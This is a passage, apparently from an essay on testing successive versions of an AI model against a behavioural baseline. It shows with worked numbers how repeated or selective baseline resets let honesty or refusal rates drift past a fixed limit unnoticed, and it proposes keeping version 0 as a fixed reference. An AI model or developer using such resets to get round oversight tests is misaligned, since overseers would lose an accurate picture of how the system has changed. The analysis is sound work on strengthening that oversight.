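But the successive baselines also form a chain, so permitted changes can add up across resets. With a limit of 10 points and no resets, candour can fall by at most 10 points over 20 updates. If the developer resets the baseline once, it can fall by up to 20 points, and with resets after every fifth update, by up to 40. Resetting after every update turns the fixed-baseline test into a previous-version test, with a limit of 10 points instead of 3. Resetting less often slows the possible drift but doesn't limit its eventual total.

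Resets can also happen without anyone deciding on them. Ferrario and Hatherley describe the usual way to check for changes in a system's incoming data as comparing them with reference data, often the data used to train the current version. Each retraining on newer data then moves the reference point, so a slow change in a hospital's patients might never look large.

Deliberately resetting the baseline to version 10 differs from comparing each version with the last only if the person deciding asks whether version 10 is good enough to be the new baseline. They can answer that with direct evidence about version 10. If they ask only whether it is close enough to the current baseline, small changes can still add up across resets. If every new baseline has to meet the same demanding standard, the number of resets doesn't matter, because none of them relies on the one before.

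Resetting the baseline works only if the standard stays the same, and it may not. Reviewers who have grown used to version 10 may find it acceptable, although they would have rejected it two years earlier. Where the boundary is indeterminate, they could also choose the more permissive reading at each reset, and each choice would be allowable by itself. They are more likely to notice either problem if they compare every proposed baseline with version 0 as well as with the current baseline. Under the FDA's guidance, an application for a modified device should describe relevant changes since the last clearance, including those that did not require their own application, but the agency does not ask for a comparison with the first version the company sold.

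A developer can also reset the baseline for some scores and not others. Suppose the test allows each score to fall at most 10 points below its baseline. Version 0 gives the honest answer in 70 per cent of conversations and refuses 98 per cent of dangerous requests. By version 10, honesty has risen to 85 per cent and refusals have fallen to 92 per cent. The developer wants to keep the gain in honesty. If it makes version 10 the baseline for every score, later comparisons will not count the six-point loss in refusals. After two more such losses, each followed by a reset, refusals would be down to 80 per cent without ever failing the test. If the developer resets only the baseline for honesty, it keeps the gain, and refusals fail the test as soon as they fall below 88 per cent.

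This approach requires the developer to have a reason for each score it resets, and it works best for intended changes. For a few tendencies, the developer may decide never to lower the baseline. Refusing to help build a biological weapon is a good candidate, because the first version is unlikely to have refused too often and later versions could do great harm if they refuse less. Frequent resets do little harm for tone or length of answers, where there is no special reason to treat the first version as the standard. In either case, the developer should keep version 0 in working order, or at least save its answers to the test questions, because otherwise nobody can check how much the system has changed across resets.
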